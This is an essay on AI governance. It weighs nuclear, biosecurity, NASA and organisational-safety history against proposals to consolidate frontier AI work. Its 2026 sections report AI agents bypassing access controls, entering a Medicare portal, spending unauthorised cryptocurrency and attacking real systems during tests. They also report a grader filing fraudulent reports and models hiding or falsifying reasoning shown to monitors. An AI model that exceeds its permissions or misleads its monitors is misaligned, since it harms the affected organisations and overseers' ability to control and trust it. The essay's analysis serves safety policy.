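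Most of the other countries were held back by the difficulty of making bomb material rather than by ignorance of how a bomb works. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment in which a few young physicists, with no weapons experience and no access to secrets, tried to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts judged credible, but they did not have to obtain the roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium that international inspectors treat as enough for one weapon. Making bomb material takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide, and no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon. Export controls, American promises to defend allies and the 1968 treaty also discouraged countries that could have afforded such plants.

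Nuclear controls were therefore much better at excluding individuals and small groups than at excluding determined states. They worked by restricting fissile material, while the information gradually spread. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used unclassified sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The LessWrong commenter's lone inventor would be announcing an idea, and ideas were the part of nuclear research that governments controlled least well.

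### Licensing work on dangerous microbes

American rules restrict who may do research on pathogens but don't concentrate it all in one institution. They began after Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria in 1995. No law prevented him from having them. Morse, who helped lead the committee that designed the government's response, tells the story in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

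Under the first US rules, in 1997, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received a select agent, meaning a listed microbe or toxin. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, causing 22 infections and five deaths. When the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax, the regulator could supply only an incomplete one. Congress then extended the rules to anyone who possessed a select agent.

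An organisation must now register with the government and show that it can handle each agent safely and securely. It must also submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needs access. Officials check these people for serious criminal charges or convictions, links to terrorism and other grounds for refusal, including citizenship of certain countries. Inspectors visit the laboratories and can demand corrections. Laboratories that handle the 13 or so most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, must also have three physical barriers and an intruder alarm, keep assessing staff after hiring them, and brief them every year on how to spot a dangerous colleague.

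In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, the joint regulator, oversaw 230 organisations and 8,902 people with active approval. It made 196 inspections and denied access to 18 people. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days. A licensing system of this size is much more manageable than a merger, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than registered laboratories.

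It is difficult to measure whether the rules made research safer, because there are no comparable figures from before them and theft may be easy to miss. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. In 2024 they again reported no thefts and filed 273 reports of possible or actual releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. But in The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, the microbiologist Paul Keim said that the inventory system would not catch a thief and gave a false sense of security. A thief could take a trace of bacteria without removing a vial and grow more elsewhere.

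### What the rules did to research

Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 in a study that they published in 2010. They counted research papers and divided them by the American funding for each pathogen. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the averages, from which it is easy to calculate a rough cost per paper:

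| Pathogen | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Approximate cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | $59,000, then $333,000 |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | $71,000, then $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | $38,000, then $59,000 |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by a factor of about 1.5 without any new rules. If the costs of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen by the same factor, something else multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by a further 3.7 and that of an Ebola paper by a further 1.5.

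The rules may explain only part of that increase. Dias and colleagues could not match particular grants to particular papers, and Morse adds that they did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Congress also greatly increased funding for biodefence after the anthrax letters. Scientists who suddenly receive a lot of money spend some of it on buildings and recruitment before they publish, which would lower the number of papers per dollar even without the rules. Funding for *Klebsiella* research, the control, did not surge in the same way, so the comparison does not remove this problem.

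Surveys offer some independent evidence that the rules burden researchers. Morse cites one from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Peter Palese, a virologist, told The Scientist that many of his own students did not want to get involved. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

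The field as a whole grew. Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year after 2002, the work spread to more institutions, and new researchers arrived, although many did not stay. Dias and colleagues had expected a few gatekeepers to take over, but this did not happen. The additional money evidently mattered more than the additional rules. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) records concern that the growth in high-containment laboratories created more chances for accidents and more targets for thieves. A government that licensed AI developers while subsidising them to beat China could get the same combination of costly compliance and faster growth.

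Outsiders have several ways around the rules. Some select agents live in American soil and animals, and a person with modest training could isolate them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* notes that the programme covers only a short list of pathogens, and that a separate set of federal safety guidelines applies only to institutions with federal funding. Synthetic DNA creates a newer gap because, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select agent rules cover whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. AI rules that listed dangerous models by name or size would similarly miss an unlisted model that gained the same abilities through a new method.

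### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union put dangerous biology into a much larger and more secret institution. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that helped the army develop them. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, the buildings did not reveal the weapons work. Western governments had little idea of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989.

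In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The laboratory was not run by Biopreparat but belonged to the same weapons programme. At least 66 people died. Most had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind, and livestock died in villages further along the same line. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later gave a second-hand account that workers had removed a clogged filter, nobody had recorded this in the logbook, and the next shift had started the machinery with no filter in place.

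Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Russian government did not admit the army's responsibility until 1992. This secrecy shut out the people best placed to make the programme safer, including local doctors, foreign scientists and residents who might have objected to an anthrax factory in their city. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn, in Hatz's summary, that secrecy can damage discussion inside an organisation. A single AI project would need some secrecy to protect its models, so it would also need outsiders who are allowed to see everything.

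The Soviet programme's accidents may have had more to do with its purpose, which was to make weapons, than with its size. An AI project whose leaders cared about safety would presumably take fewer risks. But good intentions and security checks were not enough in the United States. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax spores in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, and that one of the Army's own anthrax researchers had sent them. American rules have since focused more on insiders, and the inspectors come from separate civilian departments. A national AI project could likewise have one department run the work and another inspect it.

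### Secret patents in the Second World War

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used American patents to measure how much secrecy slows the spread of ideas. From July 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. Reviewers from four agencies examined the sensitive applications. Any one reviewer could get an order imposed, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it early. Inventors who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

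The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications, including inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once, leaving fewer than 800, mostly for nuclear inventions. The mass cancellation made it possible to compare long delays with short ones. Patents for inventions from 1940 or 1941 had typically taken about two and a half years longer than those for similar inventions without an order, while patents for inventions from 1945 had hardly been delayed.

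Gross counted how often later patents cited these inventions, as a sign that other people had built on them. Among firms without wartime government research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to be cited than one from 1940, after adjusting for ordinary differences between those years. The gap appeared among patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed later inventions without causing people to forget the original ones.

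There was no detectable delay for government contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. This suggests that a closed group can keep building on its own discoveries while slowing everyone else, which is encouraging for a consolidated AI project but less so for people who want the project itself to slow down.

Gross also searched a large collection of digitised books for technical words that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump. The secrecy orders therefore appear to have kept sensitive technology out of print, though other wartime censorship may have contributed. This is weaker evidence that the orders kept the technology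 from spies, who could learn about it without published books. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after 1945.

Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts were the most affected. At Du Pont, a large chemical company, hardly any of the new terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, although the difference from other patents had disappeared by 1949. If governments imposed similar secrecy on AI methods, large developers with government contracts might gain an advantage while small ones left the field.

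A delay of two and a half years would be very long in AI, but the wartime system depended on inventors who wanted patents bringing their ideas to a government office before telling the public. An AI researcher who wants recognition can post a method online without asking anyone. Gross also suggests that firms might avoid secrecy orders by no longer applying for patents. Governments could forbid AI researchers to publish certain methods, but they would first have to find out who had discovered them.

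### How well the nuclear comparison fits AI

The nuclear analogy has become common in American politics, often among people who want AI to advance faster. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The original project delivered speed, so a government that followed the commission or Wright would be consolidating research to move faster, which is almost the opposite of the LessWrong commenter's reason.

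Gibbons argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy, partly because nuclear weapons and AI cause harm differently. An American president can kill millions of people directly by ordering a launch. The head of an AI company decides whether to release a model, which strangers may later misuse to cause harm. Guarding a nuclear weapon prevents most of the danger, but a perfectly guarded AI laboratory could still do great damage by releasing an unsafe model. An institution meant to make AI safe would therefore need to control releases as well as research.

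Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects instead that people choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. The superpowers managed the nuclear arms race without a nuclear war, so comparing AI to the arms race implies that people will manage AI too. This is a fair warning about survivorship bias, since four decades of Cold War without a nuclear exchange might owe as much to luck as to good institutions.

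Hatz offers the best reply to the critics, which is that most uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from plans that failed, and cite the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as evidence that serious people once considered an international monopoly. If a nuclear policy worked because of something that AI lacks, that is useful to know. Hatz's reply supports studying the history, but not copying a nuclear institution and expecting the same results.

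Nuclear explosions and large language models both need finite physical inputs, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and a government can restrict their sale. This physical similarity is the strongest part of the analogy, and Belfield's chip partnership depends on it.

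Chips are much harder to police than bomb material. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so inspectors who find an unexplained stock of it have good reason for alarm. A warehouse full of AI chips could be serving a bank or a film studio, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. Algorithmic progress also keeps reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, while the minimum amount of plutonium for a given bomb design is fixed by physics.

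Trained AI models are even harder to count. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would for a stolen bomb. In this respect, weights are more like microbes than uranium. The select agent rules may therefore be a better precedent for protecting them than nuclear inventories, especially the rules' checks on staff. Researchers in the survey that Morse cites considered these checks the most effective part of the rules.

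In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The nuclear record supports them on urgency. Congress gave the US government control over atomic energy through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, while a widely accepted treaty took more than two decades. Controlling the government itself has taken even longer. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the president still has it 80 years after the Act.

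## Safety records of large organisations, including the largest AI companies

Large, closely guarded institutions ran the American nuclear tests and the Soviet biological weapons programme that included Biopreparat, and both had fatal accidents. A consolidated AI institution would need a much better record. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can keep a dangerous technology safe for long. One school holds that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. The other has studied organisations that have very few accidents to learn what they do differently.

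### Normal accidents

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. The operators thought it had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although none of the faults would have done much harm alone.

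Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. In tight coupling, each step follows so fast on the last that there is little time to stop or improvise, so failures can spread before anybody works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they were built into such systems, not because they were common.

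Adding safety devices can cause new accidents by making a system more complex. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate that designers had added late in construction to make the reactor safer came loose and blocked the coolant.

Perrow also argued that operators of complex systems need freedom to respond to surprises, while tightly coupled systems need strict central command. He doubted that one organisation could provide both. A larger and more bureaucratic AI institution would provide the central command but leave operators somewhat less freedom.

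Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, because an experiment can usually wait. That describes AI research less well now that AI agents work for hours on live computer systems, faster than anyone can read their logs. Slower development would loosen the coupling again by giving people time to notice a fault and stop. Perrow's theory therefore supports slowing development, as advocates of consolidation want, but not concentrating it in large institutions. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow recommended breaking up concentrations of hazardous material and economic power so that unavoidable failures would do less damage. This is good advice if each failure harms only its surroundings, but it would not help if a single failure at any AI developer could harm the whole world.

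### High-reliability organisations

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a Californian power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Carrier crews, many of them barely out of school, launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and explosives.

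The researchers found that a carrier's crew avoids Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. Officers command by rank in quiet periods. During busy flight operations, authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and honoured the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

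In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five habits of organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents. Their members treat small failures as warnings, resist simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, practise recovering from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise decide. Bureaucracy can support some of these habits through training and practice, but the last one requires senior people to defer to juniors who know more.

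The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is large, bureaucratic and compulsory, and it seems to work. It is probably the best precedent for the institution the LessWrong commenter wanted. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy created strict rules for the design, materials and testing of everything that keeps water out, and made builders document their compliance. It has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which had not completed the certification.

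However, SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose. Engineers know what seawater does to a pipe, and they can test the pipe before the submarine dives. La Porte and colleagues found that high-reliability organisations understood their technology extremely well and repeated the same operations many times. AI developers build something new every few months and often cannot explain its behaviour. A respondent to *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* thought companies designing chips and self-driving cars were a better comparison, since they also create new systems in stages. The high-reliability researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their early studies could not show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits.

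### Nuclear weapons and the space shuttle

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, some of which had begun with a safety measure. The history had seemed difficult for Perrow's theory to explain, because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion and the Air Force spent heavily on preventing one.

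During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and raised the sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun and were starting down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

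In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Part of its job was to watch the missile-warning radar there and report if the Soviet Union had destroyed it. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders could have lost contact with both and mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan also thought that military discipline, which the high-reliability school considered an advantage, made it harder to learn from mistakes, because it encouraged loyalty and secrecy, and officers protected their organisations by blaming junior operators. La Porte replied that high-reliability researchers were explaining why some organisations did better than anyone expected, and had never claimed to have found any that could not fail. The dispute is partly about what standard to use when judging safety. Avoiding nuclear war for decades is an impressive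 record, but a few more unlucky coincidences could have ended it.

NASA's two shuttle disasters show more directly how a hierarchy can stop a warning. On the evening before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch because the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the dispute.

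The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and judged the damage acceptable, and each safe return made slightly worse damage seem ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA's rules also required numerical evidence, but the engineers had only a few measurements and a strong suspicion.

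In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked three times for photographs of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators found that NASA had expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. They also found that the shuttle programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and recommended a separately funded technical authority.

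A long chain of command can lose warnings even if most managers behave reasonably. If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each forwards it 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. A second, independent route of the same length raises this to 65%, and a direct line to the top raises it to 80%. Both changes also let through more false alarms, which managers would otherwise filter out. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AGI project includes a direct line, and its safety cases would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. NASA's experience suggests that these two features matter more than the number of rules.

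### Why large AI organisations may find it hard to stop

In his 2023 post, Arnold drew on his experience as a manager to explain why he doubted that a large AI company would stop when it needed to. Staff waiting for instructions make it hard for a manager to think. Telling them to do nothing lowers morale, letting them find their own work may lead them to keep making AI more powerful, and giving them new projects takes attention away from the danger. Staff may also fear for their jobs and press for an early restart, unless the company has told them in advance what they will do during a pause.

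Arnold expected many employees to follow the wording of safety procedures while working around their purpose. People who do not believe in a risk tend to do this, especially if previous employers have made them follow pointless procedures. He therefore advised new AI companies to stay small until they had a good safety culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew. He thought larger companies would have more people who resisted a change of culture.

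This advice counts against consolidation, since a merger would immediately create a very large organisation and combine several cultures. But some of the obstacles Arnold describes come from competition. If a single institution did all the frontier work, researchers who disagreed with a pause could not leave for a rival in the same country, and a government could guarantee their salaries. Distracted managers and token compliance would still be problems.

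Arnold's main example of an organisation becoming safer was Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa. It reported a large fall in its rate of "serious safety events" over about eight years of changes to its management and culture. Arnold used this as a rough guide to how long an AI company might need. By that measure, an AI company that began when he wrote would finish in 2031. Its task would also be harder, because hospitals find out sooner about fatal mistakes.

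The hospital example is weak evidence. Arnold did not know how Genesis defined its measure and was not sure he believed the results. The organisation was reporting its own success, there was no comparison group, and hospitals whose programmes failed would have had less reason to publish.

Arnold's evidence from biology is also anecdotal. Someone who had worked in a laboratory told him that staff generally put as little effort into safety as they could, while their leaders argued for the lowest safety classification they could justify. Some rules seemed excessive, such as washing for a full 15 minutes after getting something on one's hands, and staff thought they were meant to protect the institution from blame. The respondent whose wife had seen colleagues postpone changing their filters thought people relaxed because nothing bad had happened. This closely resembles Vaughan's account of NASA,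 but the evidence is second-hand and comes from a few unnamed laboratories, and none of Arnold's informants had counted how often such lapses occurred.

Surgery provides better evidence about token compliance. In 2009, researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short safety checklist. Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found that the death rate had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance. The hospitals had reported near-universal use of the checklists, but Lucian Leape, a leading expert on patient safety, thought the most likely explanation was that many surgical teams had not actually used them. Ontario's hospitals also had a lower death rate to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Still, if a government ordered AI researchers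 to complete a safety review, many could fill in the forms without becoming much more careful.

OpenAI has since shown that a large company can pause training, at least briefly. The journalist Alex Heath, whom thezvi quotes, reported in 2026 that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Arnold was worried about indefinite pauses, which are much harder to sustain.

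### Caution from outside

The respondent who credited regulators with creating safety cultures explained that companies fear fines and public embarrassment, so they appoint people to prevent both. The respondent's examples were banks in large economies other than the United States, biomedical research and most high-reliability organisations. In the respondent's view, Arnold had described why companies fail to regulate themselves, and mandatory oversight would supply what self-regulation lacked.

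The history of the American nuclear power industry partly supports this. After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers.

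Regulation does not guarantee that a company is careful, even if careful companies tend to be regulated. Boeing's 737 MAX passed government certification, in which Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for the regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Navy's submarine programme has a good safety record, although the Navy largely oversees its own safety there. Regulation seems most likely to help when inspectors understand the technology, are independent of the company and can stop its work.

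Another of Arnold's respondents suggested a rule from other industries that lets any employee stop work they consider unsafe. Arnold called this his dream, but thought AI laboratories were several steps away from it. The rule would resemble a junior sailor's power to halt a landing. It would probably fail for the same reasons NASA's engineers did if managers could make anyone who stopped work justify the decision with evidence that did not yet exist.

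### Misbehaving AI agents in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of three of the last four, all from June, only in August or September. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

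OpenAI also uses AI models to grade the work of other models, and this safeguard sometimes failed. The grader in the hospital-data case did not consistently mark the agent down. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that such graders can make misbehaviour more common, because a model that cheats undetected is rewarded and learns to cheat again. In October a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that work, having evidently monitored only part of it before.

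The best-documented delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, 12 weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about the wait. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

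OpenAI's leaders sometimes knew about an incident for weeks before the public did. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that they kept one case hidden while they dealt with the fallout from the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour, but The Next Web points out that the company had signed a European code that requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of them. That deadline does little to speed up reporting of breaches that go unnoticed for months. On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary rules and six case reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

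Anthropic's record is smaller but in some ways more revealing, because the company revised its own account. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said in their written reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that this assessment had been too generous. When researchers re-ran the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued anyway. Anthropic now blamed its models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and their willingness to do harm to finish a task.

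Small faults combined in the way Perrow described. An outside contractor had built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models there was no connection, had not specified which systems they could attack, and had turned off the usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. The harm came from a safety measure, as it did at the Fermi reactor and Volk Field.

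A researcher who studies high-reliability organisations could answer that ordinary discipline would have prevented the four incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access during tests and the model took unauthorised actions. Isolation would not help with a system that needs the internet to do its job.

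Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed some. It found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also concedes that its audits before release gave no warning, and that it could not find a single root cause. In one case the model stopped by itself once it identified the target as real, but in most re-runs it kept attacking. Weick and Sutcliffe would count that case as a near miss rather than a success.

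Several safeguards may protect less than they appear to if the same argument can get past all of them. Anthropic's new monitors for blocking dangerous actions as they happen would have caught the incidents, but a set of monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, because the reasoning led them, too, to classify the targets as simulated. Suppose a company has three monitors that each independently miss 10% of ordinary misbehaviour. Together they miss only 0.1%. If one case in twenty involves an argument that gets past all three, they miss about 5% of all cases, roughly fifty times as much.

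### Whether small developers are safer

None of these incidents shows that large companies are more dangerous than small ones, since large companies disclose more, partly because journalists, governments and victims scrutinise them. Few small developers publish anything comparable, and many could not afford to search hundreds of millions of records for an unnoticed accident.

Small developers have fewer chances for a rare accident to happen. Suppose a large company runs its agents 100 million times and has one serious incident per 10 million runs, or about ten in total. A small developer with ten times that incident rate, but only 100,000 runs, has about a 90% chance of having none. These numbers are invented, but a difference in scale could easily make the less careful developer look safer.

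The record does not directly test consolidation either. OpenAI and Anthropic are large, but they compete with each other, release new models quickly, and have no resident government inspector with the power to stop their work. A supporter of consolidation can fairly say that they failed because nobody has made them slow down. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes a researcher, Coxon, who did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but resigned over fears that competition would eventually make even a careful company accept more risk. The article also cites the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades for company policies and practices, in which Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for preparations against existential danger.

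Having separate companies may also have helped bring these cases to light. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, Anthropic published its first three incidents and urged other developers to search their records. In a single project, the people deciding whether to search the records would also have to answer for what they found.

### Outside checks on a company's safety claims

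In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public has to take such an argument largely on trust unless an outsider checks the evidence.

METR reviewed part of an earlier report, from February, after Anthropic shared some unpublished material with it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. A company can be right about a risk without having good enough evidence for its view, as NASA's managers were about the seals on 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*.

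If a leading developer did not make a convincing case that the risk was very low, governments should hesitate to let any large institution be the only judge of its own work. METR's finding does not, however, show that the risk was high or that Anthropic's safeguards had failed. METR could see evidence that the public could not, which counts in favour of outside evaluators. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information with METR. But Anthropic chose to grant this access, and another company could refuse.

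### Staff who fear their own models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

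Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show what share of employees agree. It does fit other accounts, including that of an insider quoted by Fortune (2026), who said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building. Several of Mills's sources, however, thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both views could be true if the senior employees were researchers and the executives were not. That would resemble NASA in 1986, when the engineers who understood the seals were more worried than the managers above them.

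Both companies are discussing keeping their most powerful models for internal use. A closed national project would do much the same. But several of the year's worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

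A consolidated institution would probably hire many of the same researchers and inherit the same models, so it would start with these disagreements. Mandatory oversight could allow worried staff, some of whom now take their concerns to reporters, to go to an inspector with the power to act.

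## Who trains the leading models and who invents the methods

An institution can slow only the work it controls, so the case for consolidation depends partly on where the decisive work happens. The LessWrong commenter who favoured big laboratories by four or five to one did not say whether a breakthrough meant training the first AGI or inventing the method behind it. A few rich companies do nearly all the frontier training, but people have invented methods in many more places, some of them using only one machine.

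### The leading models

Companies trained nearly all of the prominent AI models of 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), counts 95 notable models that year. Companies made 87, universities made one, companies and universities made five together, and other organisations made two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea five. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the same survey, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Epoch AI, which supplies the data, keeps adding models to its list, so the two counts probably come from different dates.

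Epoch AI chooses the models on its list by hand, including those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. These criteria favour large developers, because beating the state of the art usually takes a lot of compute and a famous company's model attracts attention more easily. A university group that trains a small model to test a new idea may not appear. The list is therefore good evidence of who trains prominent models but poor evidence of who does important research.

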